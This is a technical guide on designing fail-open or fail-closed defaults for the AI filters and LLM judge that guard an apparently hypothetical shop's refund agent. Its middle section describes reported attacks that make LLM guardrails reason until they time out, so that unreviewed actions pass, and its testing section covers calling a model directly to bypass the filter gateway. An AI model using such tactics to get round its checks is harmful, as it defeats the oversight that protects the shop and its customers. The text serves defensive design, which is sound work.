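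But a trick that gets one 60-dollar refund will probably work again. The shop could limit unchecked refunds to a total of 600 dollars a day, but fraudsters might take the full amount every day. If the shop receives 1,000 claims a day and the judge fails to check 3% of them, blocking all 30 unchecked claims costs at most 150 dollars a day. Blocking is cheaper here even for small refunds, because the relevant loss is the total paid out before the shop notices the trick and stops it.

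### When other filters are still working

If one filter fails and another allows the request, the request is less likely to be harmful than if no filter had checked it. If the second filter has a miss rate of m and a false-block rate of f, its approval multiplies the odds that the request is harmful, q / (1 − q), by m / (1 − f). The table starts from q = 4.8%, as in the attack example, and assumes each working filter has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 2%.

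| Other filters that returned "allow" | Chance of harm | Average cost of allowing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 48C | Block |
| One | 0.51% | 5.1C | Block |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 0.05% | 0.5C | Allow |
| Two that tend to miss the same attacks | 0.35% | 3.5C | Block |

The last row uses the 6.8% joint miss rate from the earlier example with easy and hard attacks. With two good filters, the shop can justify proceeding without a third, but only if it has measured how often the two miss the same attacks.

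The remaining filters also have to check for the same harm. The shop's pattern rules and content classifier miss nearly every false refund claim, so passing them barely changes q when the judge is down. The courier check would help much more, but it should run on a different service from the judge because one outage might otherwise stop both.

### Defaults in other software

OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. The 2025 edition added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" in tenth place, one of two new entries according to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten*. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* explains that the category includes systems that fail open when they should deny access, and recommends designing them to fail closed.

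MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses. CWE-636 is one, and several others match failures in AI filters, such as ignoring a program's return value, detecting an error without acting on it, and catching every kind of error with the same code.

OWASP's list shows that the advice to fail closed is mainstream, but it doesn't measure how much harm open failures cause. Public examples were scarce when MITRE wrote its CWE-636 entry in 2008, which MITRE attributes to design flaws being hard to fix and therefore rarely reported. MITRE also says that designers usually choose to "fail functional" to reduce the cost of administration and support. C should include that cost. A system can meet the definition of CWE-636 if a more secure fallback was available, even when failing open was cheaper.

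Two widely used infrastructure programs let the operator choose and block by default. Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, can send each change to an outside service, called an admission webhook, for approval before making it. If the webhook is unreachable or times out, a setting called `failurePolicy` determines whether Kubernetes rejects the change (`Fail`) or continues processing it (`Ignore`). The default is `Fail` in the current version of the interface but was `Ignore` in the beta version.

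A strict webhook can block its own restart. Suppose it must approve every new program on the Kubernetes system where it runs, including its own replacement. If it crashes, Kubernetes can't start a new copy because there is no running copy to approve it. Administrators avoid this by exempting the webhook's own part of the system from its checks. Likewise, restarting the shop's refund judge must never require the judge's approval.

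Envoy, a program that relays traffic between services, can check each request with an external authorization service. Its `failure_mode_allow` setting is off by default, so Envoy rejects the request if the authorization service is unreachable or returns a server error. Turning the setting on lets unchecked requests through in both cases. Much of Envoy's traffic comes from other programs, which can often retry a moment later, so rejecting requests briefly tends to do little harm.

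### Browsers and revoked certificates

Web browsers, by contrast, failed open for years when they could not find out whether a website's certificate had been revoked. A website proves its identity with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. If someone steals the website's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to check for this by querying the authority through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A browser that rejects the certificate when it gets no answer uses "hard-fail" (fail-closed), and one that accepts it uses "soft-fail" (fail-open). Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* reported after the 2014 Heartbleed bug that all browsers used soft-fail by default.

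Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, had tested this three years earlier. As he described in ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), he routed browsers through a program that answered every revocation query with an error. Internet Explorer and Safari gave no sign of a problem. Firefox only removed a mark it normally shows for higher-security certificates. Chrome on Windows and Mac displayed a small warning, which Langley thought many people would ignore.

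An attacker who can intercept a user's connection to a website can usually block the revocation query as well. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012), Langley therefore compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Even a successful query took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and it revealed to the certificate authority which website the user was visiting.

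Langley nevertheless opposed hard-fail. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), he argued that queries often fail for innocent reasons. For example, a hotel network may require a login on a secure page while blocking access to the authority's servers. Hard-fail would also give attackers a new target, because taking down those servers would take down every website that depended on them. In 2011 he had predicted that a six-hour outage at a large authority would make some site operators reconsider using secure connections at all.

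The decision rule helps explain why neither setting worked well. By one estimate in a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker, about 10% of OCSP checks fail because of network errors, so an attacker who blocks every query is only ten times as likely as an honest website to leave the browser without an answer. With L = 1,000C, hard-fail would do less expected harm only if more than about 1 connection in 10,000 involved a revoked certificate in an attacker's hands, and the true share was probably far lower. Allowing the connection did less expected harm, but it made the check almost useless against the attackers it was meant to stop.

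Not everyone accepted Langley's account. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* recommended Firefox's optional hard-fail setting and said that GRC's staff had used it without problems since it became available. One organisation's experience is weak evidence of how the setting would work on hotel networks or during an outage at a major certificate authority. According to ImperialViolet (2014), GRC also argued that a revocation list the browser downloads before an attack still protects the user during it. Netcraft agreed that this could help, but noted that for most websites Chrome would rely on OCSP and never download the list.

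Langley made an exception for signed programs and documents that arrive by e-mail. A soft-fail check is useful there because someone who can send a victim a file usually can't also block the victim's revocation queries. The same distinction matters for AI filters. A customer may be able to make an LLM judge fail if it reads the customer's own text, but has much less opportunity to make a courier's database fail.

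Browser makers eventually changed how the check works. Chrome began sending users lists of important revocations, so an attacker would have to block updates continuously from the time of the revocation, not just during the attack. Since version 137, Firefox has consulted a compact local list that it updates every 12 hours, as Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) explains. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* lists hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible" as a goal. A local list makes hard-fail more practical because the browser no longer needs a server's answer for each connection.

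Besides better failure handling, privacy was a reason for the change. Let's Encrypt, a major certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 mainly to protect users' privacy, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025).

The comparison with AI filters is limited because an authority can publish a certificate's status in advance, but nobody can prepare a verdict on a refund claim that a customer hasn't written yet. The shop can store its pattern rules and order prices locally, but it will still need the judge for claims it can't settle with those.

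### Attacks that make the judge too slow

The revocation attacker cuts a connection, but an attacker can also overload an LLM judge through the text it reads. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that make LLM-based guardrails reason for far longer than usual before returning a verdict. In one test, an agent attempted ten tasks on a shopping website while a guardrail checked each action. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks and checks averaged 1.3 seconds. Under attack, with no time limit, it completed four and checks averaged 35 seconds.

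Zhou and colleagues then added a 30-second limit to each check. When the program allowed actions after a timeout, the agent completed six tasks, but ten checks timed out in the checkout task and the agent submitted a payment that the guardrail hadn't reviewed. When the program blocked actions after a timeout, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. With only ten tasks, differences of one or two completions may be chance, but the unreviewed payment and the blocked actions resulted directly from the two settings.

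The program faces the same choice, to allow or block the action, when the judge reaches a limit on the length of its reply before giving a verdict. In another test, a guardrail reached its limit and let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whether the program is set to allow or to block in such cases.

That conclusion holds for an attacker who only wants to cause trouble, such as a competitor who might be happy to see the shop's refunds stop. A fraudster who wants money gains nothing from a blocked refund. The two outcomes also cost the shop different amounts, L for an unreviewed payment and C for a blocked honest claim.

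But one attack can block many honest requests. In the same study, an attack on one of several agents sharing a guardrail made the others wait between 113 and 146 seconds and cut total throughput by 23.3%. Suppose each harmful request that overloads the judge also leaves n honest requests without verdicts. Blocking all of these requests costs nC, and allowing them all costs L. If L = 1,000C, blocking costs less as long as each attack stops fewer than 1,000 honest requests. A large shop with one shared judge could exceed that number, so it would need to limit how many honest requests one attack can affect, as well as choose a default.

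### When a refusal causes harm

The rule can make blocking look safe if the team counts only lost sales and annoyed customers in C. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) argues that a refusal can also be dangerous because it can withhold a warning or a remedy. For example, a security tool might suppress an unfamiliar idea that someone needs in order to recognise a vulnerability.

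Amer and colleagues also prove that if a model can produce every possible finite text, a filter can enforce a policy without mistakes only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output violates it. For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Amer and colleagues stress that the proof sets no minimum on the average error rate, so it doesn't show that filters often make mistakes in practice. They also stress that their examples of harmful refusals are possibilities, not findings. The theorem doesn't cover timeouts, but the warning against treating C as zero also applies to a failed check. A team can follow that warning and still conclude that it should block.

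The paper's bound on losses under attack in fact favours blocking in the example above. If attackers make a share α of all requests, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the average loss per request is at least α × σ × λ, however accurate the filter is on ordinary traffic. In the shop's example, failing open lets attackers succeed at least half the time, unless another filter stops them. The average loss is then at least

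0.0001 × 0.5 × 1,000C = 0.05C

per request. Blocking the 0.1% of harmless requests that fail by accident costs only 0.001C.

Amer and colleagues also say that a program can exactly enforce a policy that names specific forbidden actions, if the program can observe and stop every action. "Never refund more than the order cost" meets these conditions if all refunds go through the payment system and that system has the correct price. "Never pay a fraudulent refund" doesn't, because fraud depends on facts that the payment system can't observe. The price rule can keep limiting the shop's losses when the judge is down, but it can't replace the judge.

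**Crisis messages.** Suppose a customer writes to the shop that she has swallowed some of the cleaning fluid she bought, and the content classifier crashes. A fail-closed program might reply only that something went wrong. If she then waits and tries again, the delay could be dangerous. The harm from blocking is as serious here as the harm the classifier is supposed to prevent. If L and C are equal, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 50%.

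Sending the message to the model unchecked is also dangerous, because the model might give bad medical advice. It is better to keep the model's answer blocked and show a fixed message with emergency numbers, written and checked by people in advance. The program can't tell which messages describe an emergency while the classifier is down, so it has to show this text after every such failure. A customer asking about a late parcel may find the text odd, but it does the shop very little harm.

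An agent may have completed part of a task when a check fails. Suppose a customer asks for a refund instead of a replacement blender. The agent cancels the replacement, and then the judge times out while checking the refund. If the program blocks the refund and stops there, the customer receives neither the blender nor her money back.

The shop can reduce this risk by getting the judge's verdict on the refund before the agent cancels anything. It still has to make sure the amount and the account don't change afterwards. If the second step fails anyway, the program can undo the first by restoring the replacement order. The shop should write the undo step in advance as ordinary code. If the agent had to invent one, that new action would need a verdict from the judge that has just failed.

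An agent can't undo some steps, such as sending a parcel or an e-mail, and should leave these until last where it can. Where it can't, C should include the harm from stopping halfway, and the threshold for blocking will be higher in the middle of a task than at the beginning.

### Operators who switch the filter off

A filter that blocks too many honest requests may not stay in use. In the Mozilla Support question *Disabling OCSP*, an administrator reports that revocation checks were failing at random for all of an organisation's internal websites, and that the organisation had temporarily switched the checks off. This is one anecdote, but the motive is similar to the one MITRE gives for designs that fail functional.

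Switching a filter off is worse than letting it fail open because the shop then loses every verdict, including the correct ones. In the earlier example, a judge with a 10% miss rate let through 9.7% of frauds when fail-closed and 12.7% when fail-open. With the judge off, nearly all frauds would pass. If p is the share of time for which frustrated staff would switch off the fail-closed version, fail-open lets through fewer frauds when

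0.097 + p × 0.903 > 0.127,

which is when p is more than about 3.3%. That is only one day a month. (This assumes that nobody would switch off the fail-open version.)

The result changes again if attackers can cause failures. If they make the judge fail on half of their claims, a fail-open judge lets through 55% of frauds and a fail-closed one 5%. Fail-open would then be the better choice only if staff kept the fail-closed judge off more than 53% of the time.

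The possibility that someone will switch the judge off is therefore a good reason to fail open (allow requests when the judge fails) if failures are random and the loss is small. If attackers can cause the failures, the shop should instead try to make the judge fail less often. It should also record who can switch it off, and limit refunds while it is off.

### Choosing a default for each check

Few teams can estimate q to within a factor of ten, so they need a default that doesn't depend on an exact figure. The default in the table depends on the size of the loss, whether the shop can undo it, and whether the person sending the request could make the check fail. A loss counts as large if the total lost before anyone would notice is hundreds of times the cost of the wrongful refusals over the same period. The shop can undo a loss if it would notice in time and could reverse the action.

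If the team can't answer one of these questions, it should assume the loss is large, the shop can't undo it and the sender can cause the failure. If a refusal could endanger someone, "block" means withholding the model's answer and showing the fixed emergency text. In the middle of a task, "block" means stopping the task and undoing completed steps where possible.

| Loss if harmful | Can the shop undo it? | Can the sender cause the failure? | Default without a verdict | Example |
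|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | No | Allow and log | Adding a note to the customer's order |
| Small | Yes | Yes | Allow up to a daily total, then block | Store credit that the shop can cancel |
| Small | No | No | Allow up to a daily total, then block | Posting a cheap spare part while the courier's database is down |
| Small | No | Yes | Block | A gift code that the customer can spend at once |
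| Large | Yes | No | Block, unless a cautious estimate of q is well below the threshold | Changing the delivery address of an expensive order before dispatch |
| Large | Yes | Yes | Block | A large store credit that the customer can't spend for a week |
| Large | No | Yes or no | Block | Refunds to a bank account |

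## Keeping the service usable when failed checks block

A shop that blocks every refund without a verdict also turns away honest customers whenever one of its own components breaks. Each refund depends on all five steps of the shop's chain: the normaliser, the masker, the pattern rules, the content classifier and the refund judge. If each step is available 99.9% of the time and the steps fail independently, all five are available

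0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5%

of the time. The shop would then block refunds for about 44 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single step. (These figures, like all the shop's figures, are illustrative.)

Slow replies can block even more requests than outages. If each of the five steps exceeds its deadline on 1% of calls, 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of requests are blocked. With 1,000 refund claims a day, the shop would block 49 because of slow steps and an average of 5 because of outages.

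Outages cause less total downtime when they overlap. If the classifier and the judge run on the same rented service, an outage stops both at once, and the shop loses 9 hours a year to that service instead of 18. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, by Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues at Google (2017), therefore counts a shared component only once. Its rule of thumb is that any component that can stop a service should be down at most a tenth as long as the service is allowed to be. For the shop to reach 99.9% availability with five steps, each step would need about 99.98%, or less than two hours of downtime a year.

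Treynor and colleagues list failing open as one remedy for components that fall short, but they say the safe choice depends on the context. In their example, a bank vault door should stay locked when its badge reader can't reach the database. The refund judge also protects money, so the shop needs other remedies, though most of these can accidentally make the check fail open.

### Fewer remote steps and one deadline

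The simplest remedy is to run the normaliser, the masker and the pattern rules inside the agent's own program. They need no network connection there, and a crash that stops them usually stops the agent as well, so they add few outages. Only the classifier and the judge remain as separate services, which cuts the time that requests are blocked to about 17.5 hours a year.

The pattern rules still need updates. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* recommends sending data to machines before they need it, so that a broken connection doesn't stop them. The shop can keep a local copy of its list of forbidden phrases and use it for up to 24 hours after updates stop, then block requests. Without that limit, the rules could keep allowing requests based on a list that is months old.

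Each remote step also needs a deadline. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* suggests choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the deadline at the response time that 99.9% of calls meet. If all five of the shop's steps met this standard, slow replies would affect 0.5% of requests instead of 4.9%. The measured response time must include everything the deadline covers. One AWS engineer traced a series of timeouts to a deadline of about 20 milliseconds that included opening a secure connection, which took longer than that on new servers.

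The customer notices only the total wait, so the steps should share one deadline. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, gives an example in which the first server sets a 30-second deadline and uses 7 seconds. It passes the remaining 23 seconds to the second server, which uses 4 and passes 19 to the third. If the shop allows 20 seconds for a whole request, and the earlier checks and the model use 12, the judge gets 8. A slow classifier could leave the judge almost no time, so the classifier also needs its own limit of, say, 2 seconds.

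Google advises programs to check the remaining time before each stage, to avoid starting work that can't finish. In a filter chain, code that skips a check for this reason must record that the check gave no verdict. If it just moves on to the next step, the chain fails open when the service is slow. The program should also discard an "allow" that arrives after the deadline, because by then the shop may have told the customer that a member of staff will handle the claim.

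### Retries

If the judge fails on 3% of calls at random, one retry reduces the share of requests without a verdict to 0.03² = 0.09%. Retrying doesn't help in a long outage, and it makes an overload worse by adding calls. Retries at several layers also multiply. In an example from AWS, a request passes through five layers that each try three times, so a failing database at the bottom receives 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load.

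The overload can then outlast its cause. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied 22 failures at 11 organisations in which a service stayed overloaded after the original fault had gone. Retries sustained the overload in more than half of them. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly cutting the load, for example by dropping requests.

The shop should therefore retry in only one place and wait a random, increasing time between attempts. It also needs a limit on retries across all requests. The default retry mode in AWS's programming libraries, described in AWS's *Retry behavior*, limits retries with a store of tokens. Each retry uses up tokens and successful requests add them back, so fewer retries are allowed when most calls are failing.

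The system should retry a check only when it returns no verdict, never when it returns a block. If the last attempt also returns no verdict, the result must stay "no verdict", even if the retry code would return a different value by default.

Even correct retries can favour fraud if "block" takes longer to produce than "allow", perhaps because the judge writes out its reasons. Take a false claim that the judge would block 70% of the time, and suppose that half of those block verdicts miss the deadline while every "allow" arrives in time. On the first attempt, the claim has a 30% chance of approval and a 35% chance of a timeout. One retry raises its chance of approval to

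0.30 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 40.5%.

The shop can check for this by measuring response times for the two verdicts separately, and should base the deadline on the slower one.

### Duplicate requests

If one server is slow, the shop can send a copy of the request to a second server and use whichever reply comes first. Google calls this a "hedged request" and recommends cancelling the other copy once a reply arrives. The shop can limit the extra work by waiting before it sends the copy. If the judge normally answers 95% of calls within 2 seconds, sending a copy only after 2 seconds adds about 5% more calls.

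Sending a duplicate call to a second server after 2 seconds helps when the first server causes the delay. It doesn't help when the claim's text makes the judge slow, as in the attacks that Zhou and colleagues tested, because the second server receives the same text. During an overload, nearly every call takes longer than 2 seconds, so the program would send nearly every call twice. Duplicates should therefore draw on the same limited store of tokens as retries.

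Taking the first reply also favours whichever verdict tends to arrive faster. If the shop sent both copies of the false claim at once, and "allow" always arrived before "block", the claim's chance of approval would rise from 30% to 1 − 0.7² = 51%. To check for this, the shop can let both copies finish on a sample of claims and compare the verdicts. On those claims, a block from either copy should stop the refund.

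### A standby filter

A second judge from another supplier can take over when the first is unavailable. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are down for only about 32 seconds a year. But Treynor and colleagues note that copies of a system never fail with zero correlation, and distance alone doesn't make failures independent. AWS adds that shared failures can have causes other than physical infrastructure. For example, two judges in different countries can fail at the same time if they load the same faulty policy file.

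If the classifier and the judge each had a standby, and one in ten outages also took down the standby, blocked time would fall from 17.5 hours a year to about 1.8.

Amazon's engineers are nevertheless wary of standby methods. *Avoiding fallback* describes an outage at Amazon's shop in about 2001. The website displayed shipping speeds, which each web server read from a local cache to avoid overloading a database. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the queries locked up the database. The whole website went down, and order fulfilment stopped worldwide because the warehouses used the same database. Without the standby method, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

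AWS's remedy is to use the standby all the time. The shop could send 10% of its refund calls to the second judge every day to catch an expired password or a changed reply format before an outage. The standby also needs enough capacity for the full load.

A standby is a form of fail-open if it is much weaker than the filter it replaces. The pattern rules would be a useless standby for the judge, since they allow almost every false claim. Even a standby judge that misses 30% of frauds gives an attacker a reason to disable a main judge that misses 10%. The shop should test the standby on refund fraud and lower the refund limit to, say, 100 dollars while the standby is in use. The standby should decide only when the main judge has returned no verdict, never after a block.

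### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a service after too many errors and tries it again later. It spares the customer a long wait for a reply that probably won't come, and gives an overloaded service time to recover.

When the circuit breaker trips, it must return "no verdict", which the chain treats as a block. If the program skips the check instead, an attacker can switch off the judge for everyone by causing enough errors. The breaker shouldn't count block verdicts as errors, because a wave of correctly blocked attacks would then trip it. When the breaker tries the judge again, each trial claim still needs a verdict before the shop pays it.

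AWS is sceptical of circuit breakers because they add a mode of operation that is difficult to test and can slow recovery. It prefers to limit retries with tokens. In a fail-closed chain, a breaker doesn't change the decision on a claim while the judge is down, so its main benefit is speed. A small shop could reasonably start with short deadlines and limited retries, and add a breaker only if waiting calls cause trouble.

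### Spare capacity and separate queues

Spare capacity prevents some overloads. In Google's example, a service peaks at 19,000 requests per second and each group of servers can handle 5,000. Four groups would be enough, but Google plans for six so that the service can still handle the peak if two fail. The shop's judge needs a similar margin, partly because retries, duplicates and the backlog after an outage add calls.

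Capacity alone doesn't protect a service from a few very slow requests. Google describes a service with 1,000 workers, only 100 of them normally busy. If 5% of requests never finish, each of them occupies a worker until its 100-second deadline expires. Those requests would need 5,000 workers, so about 80% of all requests fail.

A much shorter deadline helps, as does limiting the share of workers one customer can occupy. Google suggests a possible limit of 25% per client for a service whose clients behave very differently. The refund judge serves thousands of customers, so a lower limit makes sense. If it can handle 20 claims at once, the shop might allow two per customer and reserve five places for very long claims. An attacker could open many accounts, so new accounts should also share a limit.

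When the queue is full, the judge should reject new calls immediately, which leaves the verdict missing and the refund on hold. Google also recommends returning lower-quality results that take less computation under heavy load, for example by searching only part of an index. This is risky for a filter, because a judge that reads only half of each claim to save time leaves the other half unchecked.

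### What to offer in place of a flat refusal

The shop can give the customer more than a bare error message. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that refusing to act can itself be unsafe, as when an agent driving a car refuses to steer around an obstacle. They trained guardrails that replace a dangerous action with a safer one, and report that these balanced safety and task performance better than guardrails that only block. In their simulations of driving and online shopping, a working guardrail chose the replacement. A failed guardrail can't be relied on to do this, so the shop has to use replacements that people chose in advance.

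The suitable replacement depends on which step failed. If the content classifier is down, the model shouldn't receive the message. The program can instead show a fixed reply with emergency numbers and a menu that looks up orders with ordinary code. If only the refund judge is down, the message has already passed the earlier checks, so the agent can keep answering questions with read-only tools. These tools can still leak information, so the database should return only the customer's own orders, whatever query the model sends.

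The refund can wait in a queue until the judge is available again or an employee decides. The program should acknowledge the claim with a fixed message that gives a refund number and a date for an answer, because a message written by the model might promise money that the shop hasn't approved. Staff also need enough time and information to decide. If 49 extra claims a day lead them to approve everything, the human check has become fail-open too.

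When the judge recovers, the shop should release the queue slowly. Google warns that servers returning after a crash may immediately fail again under the full load. In its example, a service crashes at 11,000 requests per second, leaving only a tenth of its servers healthy. The load may have to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the service can recover.

A blocked request can be sent to **a less capable model**. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a 2026 guide for developers, describes this option for several Claude models whose safety classifiers can decline a request. If the developer turns it on, Anthropic's service sends the declined request either to the model Anthropic recommends for that category of harm or to one of up to three models the developer has named. The refusal stands if the category has no recommended model or if every model on the developer's list declines.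 Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a weaker model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one is not.

Only a classifier's decision to decline triggers the switch. If the first model is overloaded or has a server error, the developer gets the error. If the second model is overloaded, the original refusal stands. The documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the same trigger. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users of its chat product can edit a blocked message or send it to a less capable model themselves, and automatic switching is optional.

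This approach suits harms that depend on how much the model knows, but not refunds, because a fraudulent $60 refund costs the shop the same whichever model proposed it. It also requires a verdict that includes the category of harm, which a crashed filter can't supply.

### Stopping a refund without a half-completed payment

Consider again the customer who wants a refund instead of a replacement blender. The program can handle her request in the following order:

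1. When the agent proposes the refund, the program saves the order, amount and account under a new refund number and marks the refund "held".
2. The judge checks the saved details. The program changes the mark to "approved" only if the judge returns "allow".
3. The program pauses the replacement parcel, which it can undo, and sends the payment request with the refund number.
4. When the payment system confirms the payment, the program marks the refund "paid" and cancels the parcel.

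If the judge fails at the second step, no money has moved and the replacement is still on its way. The program offers to hold the claim and lets the customer choose whether to keep the blender.

A timeout at the third step is harder to handle because the payment may have gone through even though no reply arrived. AWS warns that retrying an action like this isn't safe unless the service is idempotent, meaning that it performs the action only once however often it receives the request. The refund number lets the payment system recognize a repeated request, so when the program resends the request with the same number, the system either pays or reports that it has already paid. Until the program gets an answer, it keeps the parcel paused and tells the customer that the payment is in progress.

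*Key insights from Amazon Builder Library* (Gulati, 2021) summarises two rules that Amazon uses for such numbers. The service records the number and the action together or not at all, and it returns an error if the same number arrives with different details. The second rule also protects the judge's verdict, because the payment system rejects a retry if a bug has changed the approved refund from 60 dollars to 6,000.

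Staff who settle a held claim by hand should use its existing refund number, so the agent can't pay it again when the judge is working again. An approval should also expire after, say, 15 minutes, because the order may have changed in the meantime.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction when a classifier stops a Claude model partway through an answer and another model takes over. Developers drop the first model's pending calls to their own tools. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a retry that continues the stopped answer doesn't repeat tool calls that Anthropic's servers have already completed.

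### An emergency switch to fail-open

During a long outage, somebody will propose turning a filter off. Rules written in advance are safer than an engineer editing the settings at midnight. The shop could adopt the following:

1. **Who.** Two people must agree, one from engineering and one responsible for the losses. Neither the agent nor an automatic monitor may use the switch, since an attacker could then trigger it by causing errors.
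2. **Which filters.** A written list names the filters that staff may switch off. It leaves out the refund judge, because held refunds can wait, and the masker, because the shop can't recall personal data it has sent out. The normaliser stays on because every later check depends on its output.
3. **How long.** The switch expires by itself after one hour, and an extension needs two new approvals. While it is on, the agent can't issue refunds.
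4. **Record.** The log shows who used the switch, why, and which requests passed without a check. It marks these requests as "switched off", not as "allow", so that they don't count as verdicts.
5. **Review.** Once the filter works again, it checks every request that passed without it, and staff undo what they can. Repeated use means that the filter needs a standby or more capacity.

In the code, the switch moves one named filter from the required list to the advisory list until a fixed time. If this would leave the required list empty, the program still blocks the request.

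The switch should apply to each request separately. Anthropic warns against controlling its model fallback with a shared flag or global toggle, because the flag can get out of sync and leave a request unprotected. In that case the request only ends in a refusal, but a forgotten flag on a safety filter lets harmful requests through.

Staff must also be able to reach the switch during the outage. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a 2017 incident that logged 350 million users out of their devices and services. Google's teams had expected to coordinate the repair over the company's own chat and video services. The article recommends keeping backup channels that don't depend on the failing service, and testing them. If the shop's switch needs a login that fails in the same outage, someone will probably look for a way around the rules.

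### The refund agent's failure plan

The plan below combines these choices, using illustrative times and amounts. It includes a row for the payment, which isn't a filter but can also fail to respond.

| Step | What the program tries first | If that fails | What the customer gets | Emergency switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | Restarts with the agent's program | Block the message | Fixed reply with emergency numbers and an order menu | Never |
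| Personal-data masker | Restarts with the agent's program | Block the message | Same fixed reply and menu | Never |
| Pattern rules | Local list, up to 24 hours old | Block the message | Same fixed reply and menu | One hour, with refunds off |
| Content classifier | One retry, then the standby classifier | Block the message | Same fixed reply and menu | One hour, with read-only tools and emergency numbers on every answer |
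| Refund judge | One retry or duplicate request, then the standby judge for refunds up to 100 dollars | Hold the refund | Refund number, a decision by the next working day, and answers to other questions | Never |
| Payment | Same request again, with the same refund number | Keep the parcel paused while staff ask the payment provider | Message that the payment is in progress | Doesn't apply |

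## Testing that the chain blocks when a check fails

The shop's failure plan depends on code that runs only after something has gone wrong, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed until they turn a small fault into a large one. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied how this happens in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines.

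"Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures" examines a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported. The researchers read the reports, logs and code, and reproduced 73 of the failures. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 92% of those 48, the software correctly reported an error that need not have been fatal, but the code for handling that error did the wrong thing.

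Simple testing or code review could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 25% of the failures, the error handler ignored the error or only logged it. In 8%, it shut down the whole system over too broad a class of errors, and in 2% it was unfinished and still contained a note such as "TODO". In another 23%, any test that ran the handler would have exposed the mistake. A further 34% involved complex bugs, often in situations the developers had not foreseen.

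If an error handler in a filter chain only logs the error, the chain fails open, meaning the request goes through even though a check failed. A handler that blocks every request stops fraud, but it also stops the agent from answering harmless questions, such as one about a late parcel.

### How far the 92% applies

Almost half of the catastrophic failures (21 of 48) came from one database, HBase, and all five systems handle large amounts of data. A later study by Chen, Dou and colleagues, *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, covers four of the same systems and two others. Of the 210 error-handling bugs in that study, 74% affected the system's availability or integrity. Testers could trigger 40% of the 210 by simulating a condition such as a network error while the system was in a simple state.

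Studies of Microsoft's cloud services give much lower shares. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that 31% of 112 serious incidents caused by software bugs involved error handling. Bugs caused only about 40% of all serious incidents in that period, so error handling accounts for roughly 12% of the total. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes 6.3% of serious incidents in Microsoft's AI services to bugs in exception handling. Malfunctioning content filters were the main symptom in 3.8%.

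These figures partly measure different things. The Microsoft study of AI services assigns each incident one root cause, such as a worn-out processor or a wrong setting. Yuan and colleagues followed each failure from its first fault to its effect on users and counted mishandled errors anywhere along the way. Even in their sample, error handling played a part in only 25% of the failures that weren't catastrophic. The 92% is a strong reason to test what happens after the first fault, but it isn't the share of all outages that better error handling would prevent.

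Few teams deliberately trigger failures in their tests. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) ran all the unit tests (small tests of single pieces of code) of eight popular applications. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests deliberately injected temporary errors. When the researchers added such errors to existing tests, they found 42 bugs in the retry code, so a team can start from the tests it already has.

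### Listing the routes and the faults

The tester first lists every route by which a request can reach the model or its tools. The shop's refund agent has four: the website chat, the phone app, e-mail, and a nightly job that reads returns forms. Developers may have forgotten others, so the tester should also list every password and key that gives access to the model or the payment system, and identify the program that uses each one. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), the notes to a trade podcast, recommends trying to call the model directly, bypassing the gateway that runs the filters. That call should fail. If it succeeds, the shop should close the route or put the full chain on it.

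The tester then injects each of the five kinds of failure described earlier into each of the five steps on each of the four routes, which makes 100 cases.

| Kind of failure | Fault in a filter | Fault in a rewrite step | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Its server accepts the call and never replies | The step crashes | Block, with the cause in the log |
| Unusable answer | It replies in prose, without a decision | The step returns an empty text | Block, with the unreadable reply in the log |
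| Partial check | It reads only the first half and returns "allow" | The step cleans only the first half | Block, with both lengths in the log |
| Check never runs | The route omits the call, but the filter stays on the required list | The route omits the step | Block, with the missing step named in the log |
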